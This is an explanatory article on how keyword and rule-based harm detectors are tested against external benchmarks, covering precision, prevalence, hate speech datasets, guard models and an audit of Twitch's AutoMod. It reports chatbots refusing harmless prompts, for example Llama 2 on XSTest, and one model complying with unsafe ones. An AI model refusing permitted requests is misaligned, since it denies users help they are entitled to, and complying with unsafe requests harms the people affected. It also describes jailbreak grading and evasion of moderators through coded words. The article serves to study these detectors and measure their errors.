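# Validating heuristic and keyword-based harm detectors against external benchmarks

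## How rule-based harm detectors work and what is claimed for them

A rule-based harm detector, sometimes called a heuristic detector, is a program that flags text by fixed rules a person can read, such as a list of forbidden words, a pattern of characters, or a count with a cut-off. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* compares a traditional rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, and the comparison also fits text detectors. The usual alternative is a guard model, a machine-learning model trained on examples to label text as safe or unsafe.

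Chat platforms use rule-based detectors to block messages, and safety researchers use them to grade chatbot replies. Language model developers use them to discard web pages before training, and *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) counts heuristic filtering among the most widely adopted ways to do that. A rule-based detector can find the words on its list, but evidence that it does so is often presented as evidence that it finds harm, which is a separate claim.

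### How the main types decide

The simplest detector is a keyword list, or blocklist, which flags a text if it contains any listed word. The builders of C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models, used a public file titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), they removed every document that contained a listed word. Even a keyword list requires a decision about what counts as a match. Google Cloud lets customers match whole words, any mention of a term, or a pattern. A program that searches only for strings of letters will find "ass" in "classroom".

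A regular expression, or pattern, describes a set of strings. For example, `fr[e3]+ *n[i1]tro` matches "free nitro", "fr33 n1tro" and "freeeee nitro". The chat platform Discord, whose paid subscription is called Nitro, recommends patterns for catching such variants because moderators then don't have to enter each one. According to Discord's *Auto Moderation* documentation, a rule can block a matching message before it is sent, and moderators can add an allow list of exceptions.

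Some detectors measure the share of flagged words in a document. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual training corpus whose filter discarded any document in which this share was too high. Native speakers had pruned the lists of flagged words to those with a systematically sexual use. The filter removed about 1% of documents in each language. It would keep a long novel with one obscene word, which C4's rule would have removed.

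Refusal-phrase matching turns the list around. Researchers who test whether a prompt can trick a chatbot into a harmful answer (a jailbreak) have thousands of replies to grade. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. So the listed phrases mark a reply as harmless, and everything else gets flagged. A chatbot that declines in roundabout language then looks as if it had complied. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a similar list missed 41 of 94 refusals that human readers had identified, mostly for this reason. Longer lists bring the opposite trouble. The one in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I do not" and "I don't", which turn up in any number of ordinary answers, and its authors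 had people review the replies afterwards. (If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the measured rate for it.)

A word list can also select which documents a trained model checks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep biology that could help someone build a weapon out of a language model's training data. They had another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on such biology, then kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers rather than in general biology papers. A document with two or more listed terms goes to a small trained classifier, which decides whether to remove it. The rest, about 92% of the main training corpus, is kept without further checks. The classifier can therefore correct the list's false positives but not its false negatives. The filter in *PLLuM* (2025), a family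 of Polish language models, instead combines dictionary and pattern rules with classifiers, so a classifier can flag a text that contains no banned word.

The invented examples below show how each type goes wrong.

| Detector | Harmless text that it flags | Harmful text that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word list containing "kill" | "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" | "Nobody here would miss you if you left for good." |
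| Pattern for "free nitro" and its spellings | "Don't click on anything that offers free nitro." | "Your gift subscription is waiting. Log in here with your password." |
| Density rule: listed insults make up over 10% of the words | "He called me stupid. Stupid!" | "I have read everything you posted this week and I want you to know that every person in this group thinks you are an idiot and should leave." |
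| Refusal-phrase matching | "That's a question for a locksmith, and I'll leave it there." | "I'm sorry your neighbour is so difficult. To get into his shed, start with the hinges." |
| Two listed biology terms, then a trained model | "Week three of the bioinformatics course covers coronaviruses." | "Here is how to make the germ pass more easily between animals: ..." |

In the last row the harmless sentence becomes a final error only if the trained model agrees with the list.

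*AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on screening the actions of AI agents, attributes such errors to the fact that rules match surface patterns, which harmful and harmless text often share. An engineer debugging a server and an intruder stealing from it may type the same command. The paper concludes that any rule precise enough to catch the attack must also flag legitimate traffic. In its test, a set of rules written on development data raised accuracy on held-out cases only from 48% to 56%. That is decent evidence about those rules, though the paper also proposes a different kind of system. The general conclusion seems too strong, because some patterns, such as the exact address of a known scam site, rarely appear in harmless text other than warnings.

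### Why people use them

People usually justify rule-based detectors by their speed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safeguards for AI systems that plan a robot's actions in a simulator. A purely rule-based safeguard added 0.00 seconds per episode, to two decimal places, while guard models that needed one call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. But not all rule-based safeguards are fast. The slowest system tested, which added 22.81 seconds, also counted as rule-based, but it applied its rules by having a language model reason about every action.

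The speed advantage has also shrunk. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts large generative guard models at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, but *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a trained guardrail on carefully tuned servers. About 90% of its calls finished within 61 milliseconds, under the 100-millisecond limit its builders set to keep users from noticing a delay.

Keyword filters can reduce the computation needed to screen documents in bulk. O'Brien and colleagues used string lookups on ordinary processors to clear most of the some 410 million documents in their main training corpus, so the classifier had to check only the rest. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% of the computation used for training. Scaling up their figures suggests that running the classifier on every document would have taken about 2.6%, if the flagged documents were about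 as long as the others. The keyword list therefore saved a meaningful amount of computation, but using the classifier alone would also have been feasible.

Rules also give the same verdict on the same text every time, until somebody edits them. This makes measurements from different months comparable, which is harder when the grader is a commercial model that its vendor keeps updating. (A wrong verdict repeats just as faithfully.)

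Word-list detectors are also readable. Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, point out that such a detector can show exactly why it flagged a text. They think this matters particularly for hate speech, because a flag may lead to punishment and the accused needs something to rebut. The argument is good but limited. Anyone can read the 6,178 biology terms and notice that "bioinformatics" is among them, but they can't learn from the list what share of the flagged documents is dangerous.

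### Four claims

Discord has an answer ready for users who wonder who decides what a harmful message is: "Easy: you do!" Moderators write up to three keyword filters of their own and can add ready-made lists with names like "Severe Profanity". This is a modest thing to sell. The platform promises to find the words, and the moderators take responsibility for what the words mean. Other users of rule-based detectors promise a good deal more, and it helps to separate what they might be claiming:

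1. The detector matches its listed patterns.
2. It detects a named harm in a named setting.
3. It detects harm in general.
4. It can replace another safeguard.

A programmer can use a few dozen test strings to check whether the software matches its listed patterns. Matching still fails occasionally. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that its refusal filter missed one reply until the apostrophes were made uniform.

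To show that a detector finds a particular harm in a particular setting, such as hate speech in the comments of a German newspaper, someone has to collect comments from that setting and decide which are hateful. Those decisions are the reference labels, the labels that count as correct in the test. Software testing cannot supply them, and they are contestable because, as Srba and colleagues note, neither researchers nor platforms agree on a definition of hate speech. Srba and colleagues say that a narrow list of slurs may have good precision, but they also cite 2017 work by Davidson and colleagues in which human annotators accepted only a small percentage of a word list's flags as actual hate speech. A list of slurs also misses any hate speech that contains no slur.

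A claim that a detector catches harm in general requires more testing than a claim about one kind of harm. Success with slurs is not evidence of success with threats or dangerous instructions, so the test has to be repeated for each kind of harm, and for other languages and settings. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim. Trained models also struggle to detect harm in general. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 such models on eight categories of harm. MetaHateBERT, which was designed to detect hate speech, caught 16% of the unsafe texts, and the researchers interpreted this as a failure to generalise. However, it caught only 20% of the hate speech in the same benchmark, so it performed poorly even on the kind of harm it was designed to detect.

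Deciding whether a new detector should replace an existing safeguard requires results for both on the same texts. Suppose the safeguard catches 70 of 100 harmful messages, the detector catches 80, and both catch 50 of the same messages. Replacing the safeguard would let through 20 messages that it used to stop, and those might be the most harmful. The detector's marginal catch, meaning the harmful messages it stops that the safeguard misses, is 30. Someone who only wants to add the detector needs just that figure, while someone who wants to remove the safeguard also needs to know about the 20.

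A detector could replace a weak filter in one forum without detecting harm in general. Anyone who claims that it can replace the filter still needs all the evidence required to show that it detects a named harm in that forum, plus a comparison with the filter.

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical detector scans 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. It flags 80% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones.

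| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 19,900 | 23,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 975,100 | 976,100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures come out of this table, which statisticians call a confusion table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all messages that are harmful: 5,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.5%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags: 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%.
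- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 19,900 out of 995,000, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 4,000 out of 23,900, or about 17%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.28.
- **Cohen's kappa** measures how far the detector and the reference labels agree beyond what chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here the two agree on 97.91% of messages, chance alone would give 97.13%, and kappa is 0.27.

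People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless messages that get flagged, with one minus precision, which is the share of flagged messages that are harmless. In this example the first is 2% and the second is 83%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.5% of the time.

Kappa is easier to interpret when the data are balanced. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human readers on 90.0% of chatbot replies, with a kappa of 0.80, which implies that they would have agreed on about half by chance. A trained classifier reached 96.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.93. Both results cover only replies on which the human readers agreed with each other, which were presumably easier to classify.

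Now give the detector from the table a test set that is half harmful, again with a million messages. It catches 400,000 and wrongly flags 10,000. Precision is now about 98%, F1 is 0.88 and kappa is 0.78. Nothing about the detector has changed. The general formula is

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate).

When few messages are harmful, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The detector would have to cut that rate from 2% to 0.4% for even half of its flags on the original million messages to be correct.

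Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in financial data, where flags can be checked against official records. Their rule flagged an economic announcement when the price of stock-index futures moved suddenly. Its precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, when there was always an announcement, and 91% on first Fridays, when US job figures usually come out. On a broad range of mid-month business days, about a tenth of which had the announcement in question, its precision was 18.3%. The formula, given each pool's own recall, predicted 17.7%, whereas averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

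Huang and colleagues say that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from one pool to another, although precision does not. But in their own counts, recall was 90% on the meeting dates and about two thirds in the other two pools. There is even more reason to expect recall to vary with harmful text, because people in different places use different words to insult and threaten each other.

Safety test sets tend to contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than live traffic does. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested three trained models on 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones. One model wrongly blocked 62 of the 600, about 10%, and still had a precision of 98.6%. The paper infers that almost nothing the models block is harmless, which is true of that test set. If only 0.5% of prompts were harmful, the same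 recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision under 4%.

In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 54.7% of the texts are unsafe. When they changed the toxicity score at which a text counts as harmful, the unsafe share fell to 24.5%, and the precision of the model with the highest recall fell from 69% to 34%. Changing the cut-off also changes which texts count as harmful, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence. But calculating precision from the model's original recall and false-alarm rate at the new prevalence gives about 37%, which suggests that the lower prevalence caused most of the drop.

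Correcting for this takes little work. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the prevalence they assume and report precision over a plausible range. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports precision at prevalences of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related adjustment to chatbot scores, weighting each kind of failure by how often its topic comes up in a collection of real conversations.

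### Where the test texts come from

A held-out test uses texts from the builders' own collection that they set aside before tuning the detector. It can expose rules that fit only the examples used to write them, but it shares every other peculiarity of the collection. For example, O'Brien and colleagues tested the biology word list on held-out scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and measured 98.0% recall and 58% precision. When they added ordinary web pages, with labels from a language model, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44%. They say this suggests that the filter removes the vast majority of the dangerous documents.

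However, the list had already flagged these web pages, so every dangerous page among them was certain to count as caught. That would explain the small rise in recall. We can therefore learn a lot from the test about scientific papers, but almost nothing about dangerous web pages that use plainer words.

An external benchmark is a labelled test set made by other people and not used to build or tune the detector. Using one removes the most obvious source of bias in the builders' favour, but the labels may still be poor and the texts atypical. For example, all the harmless texts in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark come from a single source and were classified as harmless using an automatic toxicity score.

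A test in the target setting uses texts from the users and languages the detector will face, with harm as rare as it is in that setting. *TWGuard* (2026), a project on guard models for Taiwan, kept the natural mix in its data pool, 7.2% of which was unsafe. This kind of test measures precision directly. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to read messages the detector did not flag. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 messages contains about ten harmful ones, too few to distinguish 80% recall from 60%.

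## Tests on labelled datasets the builders did not make

Automatic hate speech detection has the longest record of outside tests because researchers have worked on it since the early 2010s. Much of that work starts from Hatebase, a public database of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. Srba and colleagues call it the most popular list for this purpose and say it covers 95 languages.

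### Reading the tweets that Hatebase flags

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for Hatebase terms and found 33,458 users. They downloaded these users' 85.4 million past tweets and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers told the workers that a word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

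By majority vote, workers labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. They agreed unanimously on hate speech for only 1.3%. The "neither" group included tweets with "bird" and "charlie", which are both on the Hatebase list. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives another example, "India", which is listed as a slur although people almost always use it innocently.

The list had a precision of about 5% for hate speech in this sample. For offensive language of any kind, hateful or not, its precision would have been just over 80%. The 5% is an average weighted by how often people use each word, so a few common words with innocent uses can greatly lower it even if the rest of the list is mostly slurs. Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a list to prefer a short, precise one, and they published a cut-down Hatebase for this use.

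We can't estimate the list's recall from this study because nobody read any tweets without a listed term. Hatebase terms might have appeared in nearly all of the hateful tweets these users wrote, or in only a tenth of them.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the labelled tweets. Its overall F1 was 0.90, mostly because it handled the large group of offensive tweets well. For hate speech, precision was 44% and recall was 61%. That precision is much higher than the list's 5%, but the classifier missed about four in ten of the hateful tweets that the list had flagged. These figures may overstate its performance, because the paper describes training the final version on the whole collection and then using it to label the same tweets.

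The classifier's mistakes still depended heavily on vocabulary. It wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role. It failed to flag a tweet containing no slurs that said only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to be alive in the United States.

### Test sets gathered by keyword

Many people have reused these tweets to test new detectors. For a word list, this test can be circular, as it was with the web pages in O'Brien and colleagues' test of their biology list. Hatebase would flag every tweet in the collection, so its recall and false-alarm rate would both be 100%. A list that shares most of its entries with Hatebase would have inflated recall for the same reason.

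Precision also depends on the balance of classes in the dataset. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *EMPIRICAL EVALUATION OF PUBLIC HATESPEECH DATASETS*, compared ten datasets after reducing all labels to hate or not hate and trimming the larger class to match the smaller. Their version of Davidson and colleagues' collection has 1,430 hateful tweets and 1,430 others. Every tweet should still contain a Hatebase term, so Hatebase would have a precision of 50% on this subset, about ten times its precision on the full collection.

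Researchers collect data by keyword because hate speech is rare. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, cite estimates that less than 3% of social media content is hateful or offensive. Even at 3%, annotators would have to read about 33,000 random posts to find 1,000 hateful or offensive ones. According to Yin and Zubiaga, the builders of all existing social media datasets had raised the share of such posts, most commonly by searching for keywords or focusing on users who seemed likely to post hate.

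Search-engine researchers have a similar problem, since nobody can check every page on the web for relevance to a query. Their solution is pooling: they run many different search systems and have people judge only the pages that rank highly in at least one. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, adapted this to hate speech:

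1. They took a large random sample of tweets, without any keyword filter.
2. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets.
3. They put a tweet in the pool if any of these models gave it a high enough score for hatefulness.
4. They drew 4,999 tweets at random from the pool and had three people label each one.

About 14% of the annotated tweets were hateful. The pool can include hateful tweets without any listed word, as long as at least one model flags them because of something else in the text. But the builders of all five training datasets used keyword searches, so the models were trained mostly on hate that contains familiar words. Hateful tweets in unfamiliar language were probably less likely to reach an annotator. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on older datasets as an important limitation.

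Their counts can also be used to score a word list, although that wasn't the aim of the study. They split their 946 test tweets by whether each contained a word from Hatebase or from NoSwearing, a dictionary of profanity. The table compares that combined list with BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the rest of their data. The BERT counts are calculated from its published precision and recall.

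| | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined word list | 119 of 134 (89%) | 518 of 812 (64%) | 19% |
| BERT | 69 of 134 (51%) | 99 of 812 (12%) | 41% |

The 89% is probably too high because of how the pool was filled. The 64% is probably too high as well, since a harmless tweet full of swearing was more likely to enter the pool than one about the weather. The general pattern that the list catches more hate than BERT but raises far more false alarms is easier to believe.

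BERT also did better when a listed word was present, catching 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that had one and 4 of the 15 that did not. The two older neural networks in the study caught one and two of those 15, though 15 is a small sample.

### Moving to another dataset

Researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another to check whether it has learned only the peculiarities of the first. Yin and Zubiaga reviewed these studies and found large drops in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) moved two neural networks between Twitter datasets, and both lost more than 30 points. Arango and colleagues (2020) found losses of about 30 points for two systems that had been state of the art on a dataset by Waseem and Hovy. Swamy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT lost between 2 and 30 points, depending on the datasets.

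Some of the original scores were too high. Arango and colleagues found that the builders of one system had used the test data when extracting features, and that the builders of the other had duplicated examples before splitting the data. Two users had written 65% of the hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so a network could score well by recognising their style.

Nobody fitted Hatebase to these two users, so its score can't fall for that reason. But similarities between datasets can still raise its score. Swamy and colleagues found that models generalized well between two datasets whose builders had used similar search terms. A second dataset is a weak check on a word list if its builders used the same search terms as the builders of the first.

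Scores also change because researchers define hate speech differently. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines treat a sexist or racial slur as enough for a positive label, whereas Davidson and colleagues told their workers that it was not. A list of such slurs would look precise under the first rule and imprecise under the second. Basile and colleagues (2019) count only hate against women or immigrants. Suppose a detector flags 100 posts that are all hateful by a broad definition, and 40 of them attack women or immigrants. Its precision for the same posts falls from 100% to 40% under the narrower definition.

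Recall also depends on the definition of hate. Rahman and colleagues' two examples of hateful tweets without listed words are jibes at Republicans and at liberals. The Facebook policy that Srba and colleagues quote protects race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, but not party allegiance, so a moderator applying it wouldn't count these tweets as misses. Rahman and colleagues' annotators also often disagreed. Their raw agreement was 72%, with a kappa of 0.16, although the rarity of hateful tweets may have lowered the kappa.

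In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke the hate speech definitions behind six datasets into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes or slurs count. For example, "white men are trash" is hate speech only if the definition covers dominant groups. On their reading, two definitions include dominant groups, two exclude them and two leave the matter open.

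Khurana and colleagues then trained models on each dataset and tested them on short, obvious examples, taking each dataset's own definition into account. The models did much worse on these examples than on their original test sets. Those trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset did well on incitement to violence but only moderately on insults to groups, which the definition also covers. Validators therefore need to check how annotators applied a definition and whether the dataset has enough examples of each kind of speech it covers, as well as whether the written definitions match. Without those checks, a detector may score low on an outside dataset because of its labels rather than a fault in the detector.

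### Guard models on newer benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 extend the record beyond hate speech. Both test trained models, and neither includes a word list.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) drew about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and had each model decide whether to flag them. The datasets range from attempts to trick a chatbot to statements about minority groups. One, XSTest, includes harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. Hu kept each dataset's definition of harm and converted its labels to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the converted labels, Hu had two language models relabel 150 items, and both models' labels closely matched the converted ones (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87).

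Harsh and colleagues' benchmark is far bigger, with 79,331 items, but its variety is limited because about 85% of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automatic toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues don't list false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Tested by | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
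|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hu | 8% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Hu | 54% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Hu | 35% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Hu | 50% | 4% |
| WildGuard 7B | Hu | 11% | 13% |
| WildGuard 7B | Harsh and colleagues | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen Guard 4B | Harsh and colleagues | 16% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Harsh and colleagues | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | Harsh and colleagues | 75% | 7% |

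The first two are general-purpose language models and the rest are guard models. All are fairly small and openly available. Hu ran OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini for comparison. It missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

WildGuard appears in both benchmarks, and both of its error rates were more than twice as high in the second. One reason may be that its training data overlap with one of Hu's datasets. Another may be how Harsh and colleagues labelled the RealToxicityPrompts items. They averaged the scores of each prompt and its continuation, but say they tested only the prompts. If the models never saw the continuations, some of the apparent errors were unavoidable.

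Small choices by the evaluators can matter more than the differences between models. Qwen Guard can call a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model would have missed 53% of the harmful items instead of 16%, and its false-alarm rate would have dropped from 46% to about 7%. Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut OLMo-2-7B's misses on a dataset of moral judgements from 80% to 2%, and raised its false alarms from 3% to 73%. (A word list has no prompt, so this at least can't happen to it.)

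Testing a detector on harmless remarks people make about their own identity, and on hostility without slurs, helps show whether it relies on particular words. Hu gives an example of each. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, another general-purpose model, flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children.

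These are clear mistakes, but they aren't good evidence that the models reacted to particular words. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless items in that dataset, so it would probably have flagged the sentence whatever it was about. OLMo-2-7B missed 72% of the harmful items.

Llama Guard missed 18.9% of what Harsh and colleagues call explicit harm and 83.0% of implicit harm, and they suggest that it relies on keyword matching. Their results by category make this hard to believe. Llama Guard missed 88% of the profanity, which keyword matching should catch, and only 19% of the violence. The 83.0% is close to its average miss rate for harassment, profanity and threats, so profanity may have been counted as implicit harm.

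EthicalEye, a much smaller model in the same benchmark, behaves more like a word list. It caught 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment, but only 19% of the violence and 7% of the 103 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots.

### What follows for word lists

A word list won't necessarily do worse than a model that fails on these benchmarks, and a decent profanity list might well beat Llama Guard on profanity. Anyone with a list and a labelled dataset can measure the list's recall and false-alarm rate in minutes by counting the items that contain a listed word. Neither Hu nor Harsh and colleagues did this, though the researchers who audited Twitch's chat filter did run it on outside datasets.

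Adding words to a keyword list helps only up to a point. Yin and Zubiaga note that people have given "Skype", "Google" and "banana" hateful meanings to get past moderators. A list that included "Google" would catch those messages, but it would also flag every message that mentions the search engine. Some abuse contains no word to add, such as Yin and Zubiaga's example of a comment that tells a woman to get in the kitchen and make a sandwich. Trained models also do poorly on such cases. The best model in a 2020 study by Caselli and colleagues caught 51% of explicit abuse but only 10% of implicit abuse.

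An outside dataset with enough hostile texts that contain no slurs can show that a word list does not detect harm in general. A good score is much weaker evidence that it does, because the score may depend on how the researchers found the texts and what they told the annotators. WildGuard's two sets of results suggest that error rates on one benchmark, even a large one, do not reliably predict error rates on the next.

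Nor can a benchmark tell a moderator whether a detector is worth running. Hu combines the two kinds of error in a single cost:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × miss rate × relative cost of a miss.

If 5% of messages are harmful, OLMo-2-7B misclassifies about 12% of messages, the lowest share among Hu's six general-purpose models. A program that flagged nothing would misclassify 5%. OLMo-2-7B is better than that program only if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. The moderator has to supply both the prevalence of harmful messages and the relative severity of the two errors, since neither is in the benchmark.

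Hu has released every model's classification of every item, so a moderator considering a word list could look up which harmful items the list catches that a given guard model misses. This would give only a rough estimate of what the list would add, because each dataset has about 100 harmful items and none come from the moderator's own forum, but it would take almost no work.

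## An audit of Twitch's chat filter and tests with edited messages

A detector that catches 60% of the hateful posts in a dataset may be responding to the hostility in them or only to the slurs, and the score doesn't show which. Researchers can find out by changing a word or two in a message, keeping the rest as constant as possible, and checking whether the detector classifies it differently. If replacing the ordinary name of a group with a slur changes the classification, the detector responds to slurs. If replacing "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants" does not change it, the detector is responding to something other than the hatred, perhaps the word "immigrants".

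If an edit makes a harmful text harmless without adding or removing a listed word, a keyword list flags both versions or neither. An example is changing "How do I kill a person?" to the programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" On a set of such pairs, the list's recall equals its false-alarm rate.

### HateCheck and XSTest

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a standard test for hate speech detectors. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases in English, mostly from templates. Of the 29 groups of cases, 18 cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelt abuse, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as a remark that quotes abuse to condemn it. Each harmless case is a minimal change to a hateful one. Five annotators read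 every case, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than four of them labelled as intended, so the labels are much less open to dispute than those of most hate speech datasets.

They ran the cases through two versions of BERT and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the share of cases each product flagged.

| Kind of case | Correct verdict | Perspective | SiftNinja |
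|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" and similar | Hateful | 99% | 8% |
| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 66% | 50% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | Harmless | 96% | 4% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 84% | 20% |
| Slurs that members of a group use among themselves | Harmless | 72% | 82% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 2% | 0% |

SiftNinja correctly classified 96% of the "No [group] deserves to die" cases, but this is unimpressive because it also let through 92% of the "I hate [group]" cases. It rarely flagged text that didn't contain a slur, and it flagged friendly uses of slurs more often than hateful ones, though the two groups may contain different slurs. So in 2020 it behaved much like a list of slurs, however it worked internally. Perspective clearly responded to more than slurs, but it mostly failed to account for a "no" that reversed the meaning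 of a sentence.

Not all of the suite's tests transfer to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits tests for friendly uses of slurs and for slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of the datasets that Hu later used, applies the same design to chatbots. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part. It refused outright 24 of the 25 prompts that place an unsafe phrase in a safe setting, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular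 words or phrases.

That explanation doesn't cover every needless refusal. GPT-4 refused 16 safe prompts outright, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. No word in such a question is alarming on its own. The test also needs the unsafe counterparts, because a chatbot that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe half. One version of Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe prompts but also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

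### The AutoMod audit

Twitch is a livestreaming platform where viewers type messages into a chat beside the video. In December 2016 it introduced AutoMod, which holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator decides whether to allow them. Engadget's *Twitch uses machine learning to moderate your stream chats* (2016) described AutoMod as combining machine learning and language processing, and said it could also detect attempts to evade filters with unusual characters and emoji. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016) called it more of an assistant to human moderators than a replacement for them. According to Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*, over 80% of channels use AutoMod.

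On its *moderation and safety* page, Twitch claims only that AutoMod holds back messages it "suspects are risky" in four categories: discrimination, sexual content, hostility and profanity. This is the second of the four claims, a claim about named harms in a named setting, and it assumes that a person checks the messages AutoMod holds.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested the discrimination category. They had considered the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts, looking for one where they could test privately and where trained models did the filtering. An audit of a plain blocklist, they reasoned, would only measure how complete the list was. (It would also measure how many harmless messages the list flags.)

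The audit ran from December 2024 to January 2025. The researchers set up private streams, so nobody outside the team saw the messages, and used three bots on each. One bot sent messages, another read the chat as an ordinary viewer, and a third received AutoMod's notices, which give the reason for holding a message and the fragment that triggered it. They sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets, or about 300,000 messages counting repeat runs. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the team ended up with 30 accounts.

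They set the four filters for discrimination (disability, misogyny, sexuality and gender, and race and religion) to "Maximum Filtering". They used four datasets. SBIC is a collection of social media posts, and the Implicit Hate Corpus comes from Twitter. DynaHate was written by people trying to fool hate speech detectors, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups written by the language model GPT-3. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported share of harmless messages that AutoMod let through.

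| Dataset | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% | 70% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% | 56% |

AutoMod had its best recall on DynaHate, but it flagged harmless messages there at the same rate as hateful ones. Its precision was 54%, which is also the share of DynaHate that is hateful, so flagging messages at random would have been as precise. Roughly three quarters of all the hateful messages AutoMod caught came from DynaHate. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, overall recall without DynaHate would have been about 9%.

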